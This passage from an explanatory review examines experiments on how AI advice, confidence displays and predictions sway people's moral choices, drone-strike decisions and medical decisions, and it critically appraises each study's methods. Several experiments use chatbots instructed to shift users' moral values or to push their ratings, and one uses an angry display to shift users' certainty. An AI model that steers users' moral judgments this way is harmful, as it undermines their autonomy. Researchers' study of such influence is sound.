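Giving reasons for the advice made no detectable difference to its influence. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people dislike thinking about a dilemma, so they welcome any advice that gets them out of it. The researchers also conclude that the source makes little difference, but in both experiments, advice with reasons moved people less when it was labelled as ChatGPT's (43 points against 57 here, and 38 against 55 in 2023). The label may weaken the effect of advice somewhat, but people were clearly still swayed. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found, in a study of 1,925 people, that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, although some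 decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were less open to influence.

A recommendation to push might affect weighting, by persuading people that saving five lives justifies killing one. Or it might affect belief, by easing the doubts that Shou and colleagues found people had about the outcome. Krügel and colleagues did not ask participants how likely they thought the plan was to work, so either explanation is possible.

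### An AI system against a human majority

In Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, many people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else had given it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted the method to moral dilemmas and tested 165 people in Russia. One group answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer. Two other groups heard answers in a robotic voice that they believed came from an AI system, though an operator was playing recordings. One of these two groups also heard a sentence or two justifying each answer. A control group answered alone. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people think is right.

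The researchers report that people conformed much more to the AI when it gave reasons (d = 0.80), and that they then conformed to it about as much as to the human majority. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

This result depends on an index that the paper describes inconsistently. The index measures the distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" answers, and the researchers treat a small distance as conformity. But they write that the predicted answers came from the control group, whose views the scripted advice contradicted. If so, a small distance would mean that people had resisted the advice. The researchers' interpretation makes sense only if the predicted answers were the scripted ones. The interviews give that interpretation some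 support, since people who heard answers without reasons tended to dismiss the AI as poorly trained, while those who heard reasons credited it with knowledge of moral norms.

Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. Many people evidently went along with the human majority only in public. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds more deeply. The match between spoken and written answers suggests that people weren't just agreeing with the AI out of politeness, but the answers would also match if the AI had no influence.

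The two teams disagree about whether reasons matter, possibly because their participants received different numbers of answers. Krügel and colleagues' participants read one answer to one dilemma, while Venerina and colleagues' participants heard a dozen answers that most people would find wrong. When those answers came without any justification, participants may have decided that the system was broken.

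### Counterarguments and age

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had already given an answer, whereas people who ask for advice may still be undecided. At a laboratory in Japan, 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their judgment, read the argument aloud and judged again.

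About a third of participants changed sides: 32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

| | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Changed sides, footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in these reversals was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but older people's ratings moved significantly further than younger people's in the switch dilemma. Older participants who changed sides in the footbridge dilemma had scored lower than other older participants on nearly all the tests of memory, reasoning and other mental abilities. This pattern did not appear in the switch dilemma or among younger participants. The researchers had not registered their analyses in advance, so this finding should be tested again.

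People were more likely to change sides if they had found the judgment difficult. In the switch dilemma, they were also more likely to change if they had been less confident. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of chatbots made a detectable difference. A warning that AI is unreliable may therefore have little effect on someone who is unsure of their own answer.

The study had no group that judged twice without a counterargument, or that read the same counterargument from a person. Being asked again may itself have changed some answers, as it may have in the Denver survey about CPR. An experimenter also reminded people of their first answer just before the counterargument appeared. A third is therefore probably too high an estimate of the counterargument's own effect, and it is unclear how much of that effect depended on its coming from ChatGPT.

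### Chatbots with a moral outlook

Developers may give a chatbot moral principles to make it behave ethically, and its users will then hear those principles repeatedly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects users in two experiments whose plans they had published beforehand. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason as a utilitarian, favouring whatever produces the most well-being overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged each dilemma after discussing it.

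In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten, the harm is not worth it, so both outlooks reject the act. Let C be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the outlooks agree, and I the share rejected when they conflict. The standard method then computes a utilitarian score U and a rule-based score D:

U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

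Someone who rejects 90% of the acts when the outlooks agree and 50% when they conflict has an outcome score of U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a rule score of D = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If a conversation lowers the 50% to 30%, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Researchers can therefore use the scores to tell whether a person has come to care more about outcomes, less about rules, or both.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each version of the chatbot raised the score for its own outlook and left the other score about the same. The table gives the difference between the two groups as d.

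| | Just after the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The gap in the rule-based score shrank by about 40%, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a slight decay, but the remaining gap was still substantial. They conclude that people had internalised the chatbot's principles. People may instead have remembered their earlier decisions, since they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. New dilemmas at the last session would have been a better test.

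The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based version had higher rule-based scores (d = 0.77) and lower utilitarian scores (d = −0.75). Those who talked to the utilitarian version had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). All participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, such as compulsory organ donation and freer access to abortion.

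Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based version made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and less favourable to ten of them. The researchers calculated these indirect effects by estimating how far the chatbot raised the rule-based score and multiplying that by how strongly the score was associated with opposition to each policy. The effects on agreement with the ten policies ranged from −0.22 to −0.52 on the rating scale. The researchers found no such effects for the utilitarian version.

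Random assignment supports only the first of the two estimates, because people with high rule-based scores may oppose new policies for other reasons, such as religion or a general dislike of change. An indirect effect can also be negative when both groups have the same average support for a policy, if the chatbot raises support in some other way. The result justifies investigating whether discussing trolley problems can change people's political views, but it doesn't establish that it does.

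A chatbot could raise people's utilitarian scores without making them care more about outcomes. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that doubts about the stated outcomes can affect people's answers, and a chatbot that keeps describing the lives saved could remove those doubts.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral everyday wrongs were, from 1 to 9. One example was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating for acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 just after the discussion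 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, which happened with 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even if nothing has happened in between. This chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so some of the change might have occurred anyway. The neutral chatbot is a weak check on this because the average rating in that condition was already about 5.5. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also report that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the later changes were not statistically significant. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed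 much less consistently.

### Confidence figures, hedges and highlighted words

A chatbot can also display how sure it is. The best evidence on how people respond comes from factual questions, which have correct answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

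| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Estimated agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the highlighting did little to help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Marking a few words in red may have made the rest of the answer look certain, though the researchers did not test this.

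The figures for the whole answer and for each step did not change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. This may have been an improvement, since people who saw no uncertainty information were very confident and got a third of the questions wrong. But people who saw a figure for each step also checked less, clicking fewer links and searching the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. The researchers suggest that people may have thought the diagram was enough to judge the answer's reliability. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

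The displays differed in format as well as level of detail. One was a bar, one a diagram and one a set of coloured words. The model's uncertainty was also calculated differently for the words than for the other two. A plain list of steps with percentages might have had a different effect from the diagram.

The wording of a hedge can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a language model when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A first-person hedge may be harder to overlook because it casts doubt on the adviser as well as the subject.

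It is uncertain whether any of this applies to moral questions. People who doubt a medical answer can look it up, but no reference work settles whether to push the man. The meaning of a confidence figure is also less clear. When a chatbot gives 80% confidence that a rescue will succeed, researchers can compare many such figures with what happens. But no later event shows whether the rescue was right, so calibration in the ordinary sense does not apply to confidence that it is right. Someone who used this moral confidence figure as the probability in the threshold formula would be treating a moral opinion as a forecast.

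Chatbots can also convey conviction without numbers. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Anger Speaks Louder?*, 147 people read an AI assistant's objections to their choices in moral dilemmas. Everyone read the same words, but some people saw them in an animated speech bubble that expressed anger or sadness. The angry bubbles significantly shifted people's certainty away from their original choice, although they added no information about the dilemma.

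### Delegation and responsibility

Some people would rather not make a moral decision themselves. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, offered participants a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the decision. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an AI system they knew almost nothing about. The experimenter paid out one donation in ten.

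In a first experiment with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated the decision to the AI and 7% to the other person. In a second, with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Surveys often find that people object to machines making moral decisions. That is consistent with most participants keeping the decision, but the results suggest that people object less when they would otherwise have to decide themselves.

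In the second experiment, some participants knew that the choice was hypothetical. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (30%) than when it was hypothetical (26%), but they delegated to a person less often (16% against 21%). People who delegated also felt less responsible than those who decided themselves, and the gap was larger with the AI (3.1 against 4.1 on a five-point scale) than with a person (3.2 against 4.0). Hüholt concludes that people delegate to AI partly to shed responsibility. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because people chose whether to delegate, and those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

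Hüholt also tested whether people adjust their beliefs about AI to suit themselves. All participants, including those who could delegate only to a person, rated how well an AI could make such decisions. If the ratings were only honest assessments, they should not depend on whether the donation was real. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases.

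This comparison is stronger because the researchers assigned the conditions at random. People seem more inclined to believe in the AI's ability when that belief can justify handing over a real decision, much as Exley's students used a small risk as an excuse not to give. But the effect is small (d = 0.17), and people may instead have assumed that researchers would use a better AI for real donations than for imaginary ones. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would decide better, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. In fact, the AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

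Feeling less responsible could also change how people act on a probability. The judge in the earlier example had a decision threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose an AI system recommends detention, and the judge feels only half as bad about a needless detention because the system recommended it. The threshold then falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 4), or 11%, although the harm to the defendant is the same. If the recommendation also halved the judge's discomfort about releasing someone dangerous, the threshold would stay at 20%. The danger is therefore that a recommendation eases discomfort only about mistakes made by following it. Hüholt's experiments did not test this, because participants handed over the whole decision.

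### Advice about lethal force

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested AI advice in a simulated drone war. In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot's opinions were random, but it told participants only that it could be wrong.

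When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time and reversed their decision about firing 62% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second experiment, people also reversed most of their decisions when a virtual robot disagreed.

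Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. Whether it was unreasonable depends on what participants could have known. Suppose that a participant is right with probability r, the robot is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. After a disagreement, the chance that the participant is right is

r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q]

If a participant is right 72% of the time (r = 72%) and the robot disagrees, the chance that the participant is right is 72% if the robot is guessing (q = 50%), 50% if it is as accurate as the participant, and 22% if it is right 90% of the time. Participants changed their answers about half the time, which is roughly what one would expect if they thought the robot was about as accurate as they were. Their mistake was to assume this without having seen the robot's record. They got no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not discover the mistake,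 and in a real war an operator might not learn the truth in time either.

People who changed their identification to agree with the robot remained unsure. They rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 before the robot spoke and 48 afterwards, so they acted on its opinion without becoming convinced of it. These ratings are not probabilities that the target was an enemy, so they can't show how sure people needed to be that it was one before they would fire.

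### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied an AI system's stated probability for the same moral choice. The robot and the chatbots in the trolley experiments gave no probabilities, and Villavicencio and colleagues' uncertainty figures concerned medical facts. Green and Chen came closest to combining an AI system, a stated probability and a moral choice, since their participants saw a model's percentage before deciding whether to detain someone. But each defendant had only one score, and no participant saw the same score attributed to a person rather than a model.

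Such an experiment could use the drone task. An adviser, either an AI system or a human analyst, would put the probability that a building contains enemies at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Some participants would also see the adviser's stated confidence in that figure, and another group would get no advice. Everyone would decide whether to fire and estimate the probability themselves. Half would decide first, so that the researchers could check whether giving an estimate changes the decision. Participants would also rate how responsible they felt.

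If people's estimates followed the AI's figures more closely than the analyst's, the label would affect belief. If people with the same estimate fired more readily after advice from the AI, the label would affect weighting, and the ratings of responsibility might help explain why. The researchers would have to use imaginary cases or correct the figures afterwards, because four different probabilities for the same building cannot all be accurate.

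The experiment would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% of people firing, researchers would need about 385 people in each group. For a difference between 45% and 50%, they would need about 1,560.

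## Predictions about the person who is choosing

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about a person can change the outcome it predicts, because that person, or someone with power over them, may hear it and act differently. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, an article about forecasting armed conflict, describes how rebels may move to avoid detection and a government may use more force where a model predicts unrest. Such responses can make a correct forecast wrong or an incorrect one right.

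A forecast about the decision itself complicates the threshold formula, which treats p as a fact about the world that the decision-maker takes into account. Here, p depends on what the person decides. Someone who hears that they will probably abandon treatment can still decide to continue, so they cannot treat the forecast like a chance of rain.

### Two boxes and a prediction already made

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) examines how 1,305 people chose when they believed that an AI system had already predicted their choice. The study adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.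 Participants knew that their choice could no longer change the contents, but they did not know the prediction.

| | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Causal reasoning considers only what a choice can bring about. The contents of Box B are fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Evidential reasoning treats the choice as evidence of what the AI system predicted. If the system is right with probability a, the expected payments are

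Box B only: 3a

Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − a) = 4 − 3a

Taking only Box B is therefore better under evidential reasoning when a is above 2/3. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is correct.

No AI system predicted anything in these experiments. In the first, with 200 people, 41% of those who believed an AI system had predicted their choice gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26% of those who believed a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were about 43% and 15%. Some participants in the second experiment first chatted about their attitudes to risk with a language model, which had instructions to finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference.

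Across both experiments, the odds of giving up the dollar (the share who gave it up divided by the share who kept it) were 3.39 times as high with the AI system as with the random device. They were about 2.0 times as high in the first experiment and 4.3 times as high in the second. Naito and Shirado also report that participants' choices reduced their earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI system predicts. But they compare participants with people who always take both boxes. Because 18% of those in the random groups also gave up the dollar, the loss compared with those groups is smaller, about 7% to 30%.

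The reason people gave up the dollar is less clear. The researchers suggest that belief in the AI system's predictive power led some people to reason evidentially. Participants thought it would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them anything about its accuracy. But evidential reasoning favors taking only Box B when that estimate is above two-thirds, so the average participant should still have taken both boxes, with an expected payment of $2.14 instead of $1.86. Those who took only Box B did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. A statistical model fitted to the choices gave an 82.6% probability that the AI label had made evidential reasoning more common, which the researchers acknowledge is not decisive.

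Some participants said they had tried to outwit the AI system. They expected it to predict that they would play it safe and take both boxes, so they took only Box B. This makes no sense on either account, because Box B is empty if the system predicted that they would take both. So at least some of the effect seems to come from confusion about the game.

A third experiment gave 303 people hypothetical situations with a similar structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether they will go to interviews elsewhere. The participant must now accept or decline an interview with another company. Across the situations, 10.6% of people gave up the extra opportunity when there was no prediction, 26.7% did when an AI system had made one, and 36.6% did when a human expert had. People evidently respond to predictions from other people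 at least as much as to those from AI systems. However, the situations without a prediction also left out any link between the outcome and the person's behaviour. Some people may have declined the interview in case the first company found out, rather than because they believed the prediction.

In the last experiment, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result of each round. For half of them, the AI system always predicted that they would take both boxes. In the final round, 31% of this group still took only Box B, about twice the share in the earlier random groups. Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect survives repeated wrong predictions. This is only partly right, because the prediction was correct whenever someone took both boxes.

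Over the five rounds, the system's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But a simpler explanation is that people who kept finding Box B empty learned to take the sure dollar. They might have learned this just as quickly if the box had been empty for a reason unrelated to the prediction, but the experiment had no group to test that.

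The experiments show that people may change a choice because they believe someone has predicted it, even when they don't know what the prediction is. They don't show how a defendant would respond to hearing that they are 80% likely to reoffend, or how a patient would respond to a forecast that they will stop taking their medicine, because participants never saw a stated probability and nobody else gained or lost by their choices.

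### A prognosis that makes itself true

In medicine, the person who reacts to a prediction is often the doctor. Suppose a hospital gives 200 seriously ill patients the same treatment. Of the 100 at lower risk, 80 survive. Of the 100 at higher risk, 40 survive, but only 10 would survive without the treatment. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 20% risk of death for the first group and 60% for the second. The hospital then stops treating anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, and 200 similar patients arrive.

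| | Everyone treated | Higher-risk patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 lower-risk patients | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths among 100 higher-risk patients | 60 | 90 |
| Patients whose more likely outcome, according to the model, occurred | 140 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Pairs of one death and one survivor that the model ranked correctly (ties count as half) | 71% | 85% |

The new policy causes 30 more deaths, and each counts as a correct prediction. Someone who checked only how well the model distinguished patients who died from those who survived would conclude that it had improved.

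Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that acting on a model's predictions can harm patients and make the predictions come true, even when the original predictions were accurate. In their example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with advanced cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients it would have helped die even sooner. The model then ranks patients by survival more accurately than before. Testing the model on past records would not have revealed the danger, because the harm depends on how the hospital changes treatment in response to the predictions.

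A beneficial model can seem to get worse for the same reason. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of these patients will have one, and the model will distinguish less well between high-risk and low-risk patients. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy might stop using a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

Calibration gives a better warning in the example with 200 patients, since the model predicted a 60% risk for patients of whom 90% then died. But if the hospital responded by retraining the model on the new records, the model would predict a 90% risk for such patients, which would look like an even stronger reason not to treat them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital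 refuses ECMO to everyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, it may never find out that improved technology has made the treatment worthwhile for some of them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the change in treatment cannot have affected the outcome that the model predicts. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for decision-making goes too far, because treatments also affect outcomes that the model doesn't predict. Suppose radiotherapy does not prolong the lives of one group of patients. A hospital that used a model to stop treating this group would spare them the side effects, while their survival and the model's calibration stayed the same. The proofs also assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic and that the hospital previously treated either everyone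 or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, which makes a change in accuracy harder to interpret.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma who die because doctors predicted a poor outcome and withdrew life support. If the prediction was wrong, nobody finds out, and doctors cannot learn from the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes cases where the prediction changed the outcome from cases where the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how. After a single death, a doctor can't usually tell which happened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients on average by giving it to some randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

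Patients and families need to know how treatment would change the risk. A statement that "patients like this have a 90% risk of death" may describe what happens when doctors don't treat them. With treatment, the risk might be 60%, and the decision depends on that difference. A single risk figure based on past records combines the severity of the illness with the decisions earlier doctors made, but researchers can build models that predict the outcome under each treatment.

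### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

An unconscious patient cannot react to a prediction or give valid consent. If the patient has left no instructions, a relative or another surrogate usually has to decide. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found surrogates get this wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, but that is hard to reconcile with the review, since a coin toss between two options would be wrong half the time.

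In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preference from facts such as age, gender, education and religion. Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of a group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a language model further trained on material by or about the individual patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires.

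*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system for predicting a patient's preferences could be useful even if it were no more accurate than a relative. Many surrogates find the responsibility very stressful, and a prediction based on the patient's own words might reassure them. The system could also help patients who have nobody to speak for them. It could use information from the patient's last few weeks, while a written directive may be many years old, and decades of effort to persuade people to write directives have had limited success.

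Early tests suggest that algorithms can predict patients' wishes at least as well as relatives can. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want CPR. Three models, one using only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That figure should be compared with the accuracy of making the same prediction for everyone. If 65% of people wanted CPR, for example, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

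In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict further choices by the same patient. The treatments differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time after five examples, hardly better than guessing, and 70.5% of the time after 28. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of people who had had cancer, and real people may be less consistent.

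On the project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, researchers at the National University of Singapore report 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. They do not say how many people took part or whether participants answered before seeing the system's suggestion. If participants saw the suggestion first, they may have agreed with something they would not have thought of themselves. Earp and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model, given interviews with 1,052 people, predicted their survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would have matched about 68%.

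### What an accurate prediction would have to match

All these tests compare predictions with the answers of people who can still speak. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction about someone who has lost capacity cannot be checked with certainty. If doctors withhold treatment because of a prediction that the patient would refuse it, the patient may die, and a mistaken prediction would then go undetected, just as a wrong prognosis in a coma can. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict.

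Even a correct prediction of what someone would say may be a poor guide to what they would choose with better information. Many people overestimate how often CPR works, and some no longer want it after hearing the odds, as in the Denver survey. A model trained on answers from people who haven't heard the odds learns to predict those uninformed answers. Researchers could address this by explaining the odds before asking people what they want.

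Fear can also lead people to choose something that conflicts with their values. Earp and colleagues agree with one of their critics that the system should look for treatments that fit the patient's deeper values, and so should not rule out a drip, for example, just because the patient was terrified of needles. This is sensible, but it makes accuracy harder to define. If the patient refuses the drip and the system predicted they would accept it, a test that compares the two would count the prediction as an error. Someone would have to decide which of the patient's refusals to take seriously.

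Hospital records are a poor alternative to surveys. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. This difference comes partly from different preferences and partly from a long history of mistrust. A model that reproduced it would misjudge what some patients want, and no one could tell which patients from the records alone.

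A predicted preference is a probability, so someone must still set the threshold for acting on it. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an unconscious patient would refuse CPR. If letting someone die who wanted CPR is three times as bad as resuscitating someone who did not, doctors should withhold CPR only when the chance of refusal is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. At 70%, they should attempt CPR, even though the patient would probably have refused it. A system that reported only "would refuse" would hide the choice of threshold. Doctors would also find it difficult to learn from an unconscious patient how bad each mistake is.

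### Whether a predicted preference can stand in for consent

Critics argue that even an accurate prediction that a patient would accept an operation is not consent to it. Similarly, a friend who correctly predicts that you would lend them your car still doesn't have your permission to take it. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* argues that the legitimacy of a surrogate's decision does not depend mainly on accuracy. Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that respect for autonomy cannot justify preference predictors at all, but that they might be worthwhile for other reasons, such as honouring a patient's identity or making decisions easier for relatives.

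Software that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose cannot give the patient's consent, and neither can a relative. Even a daughter who knows her father well can only give permission on his behalf. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger et al., 2024) makes this point using two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy means making one's own decision after considering the options, no prediction can provide it, whether it comes from software or from a daughter. A more accurate prediction does help if autonomy means living in accordance with one's own values. People who hold the first view can still prefer a relative, but they need another reason, such as the relative's love for the patient or accountability for the decision.

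*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a different problem for the personalised version (the P4). If the patient once wrote about the treatment in question, relatives and doctors should read the original words and consider when the patient wrote them, to whom, and whether they were joking. Training a language model on the words loses this context. If the patient wrote nothing relevant, the model will still answer, perhaps in the patient's own style, but it will rely on patterns among other people. Marchegiani proposes a system that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and source, so that the family can interpret them.

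This is a strong argument for showing families the original evidence, but a weaker argument that prediction is never useful, because evidence about a patient can be personal without being a direct statement. For example, a patient might have made 28 choices between longer survival and better health, none of which exactly matches the decision that doctors now face. Relatives would struggle to work out from the list how much survival the patient would give up for better health, and a model might do it better. Cheng and colleagues' results offer modest support for this, although their test used synthetic patients. A hospital could show families both the prediction and the statements or choices it depends on.

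Families may also find a numerical answer hard to resist, or feel that they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families should be free not to use the system unless the patient is known to have wanted it used, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They add that disagreeing with the prediction could help a family notice that they are following their own wishes rather than the patient's. That may happen, but the experiments on advice from AI systems give some reason to expect that many families would defer to the prediction, especially if they were unsure to begin with.

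Some ethicists would have the system draft answers to questions about future treatment, which the patient would correct and approve while still competent. The approved answers would amount to an advance directive and have a much stronger claim to count as consent than an unchecked prediction. The patient's review might also reveal errors that no later test could detect. But patients might approve a plausible draft without thinking much about it, and they cannot review every possible situation. In a situation that nobody foresaw, the patient would have agreed at most to the use of the system, and the family would still have to decide how much weight to give its prediction.

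## How accurate AI systems' probabilities and uncertainty words are

If an AI system predicts a 70% chance that an unconscious patient would refuse CPR, the family can ask how often patients refused in earlier cases where the system predicted 70%, although they cannot check the prediction for this patient. The same test applies to a surgical risk score or a chatbot's forecast.

### Measuring calibration

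Suppose A, B and C each estimate the risk of a complication for the same ten patients. A estimates a 20% risk for five patients and an 80% risk for the other five. One patient in the 20% group and four in the 80% group have the complication, so the observed frequencies match A's estimates exactly. B estimates a 50% risk for every patient. C estimates a 0% risk for the patients in A's 20% group and a 100% risk for the rest.

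A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It compares each stated probability p with the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A's probabilities are off by 0.2 for eight patients and by 0.8 for the other two, so A's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0.

| | A (20% or 80%) | B (always 50%) | C (0% or 100%) |
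|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between stated and observed frequency | 0 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Pairs of one patient with and one without the complication ranked correctly (ties count as half) | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

B is as well calibrated as A, but its figures don't help any patient learn whether their own risk is high or low. C separates high-risk from low-risk patients as well as A does but is overconfident. The Brier score penalises both faults, so a poor score alone does not show which one a forecaster has.

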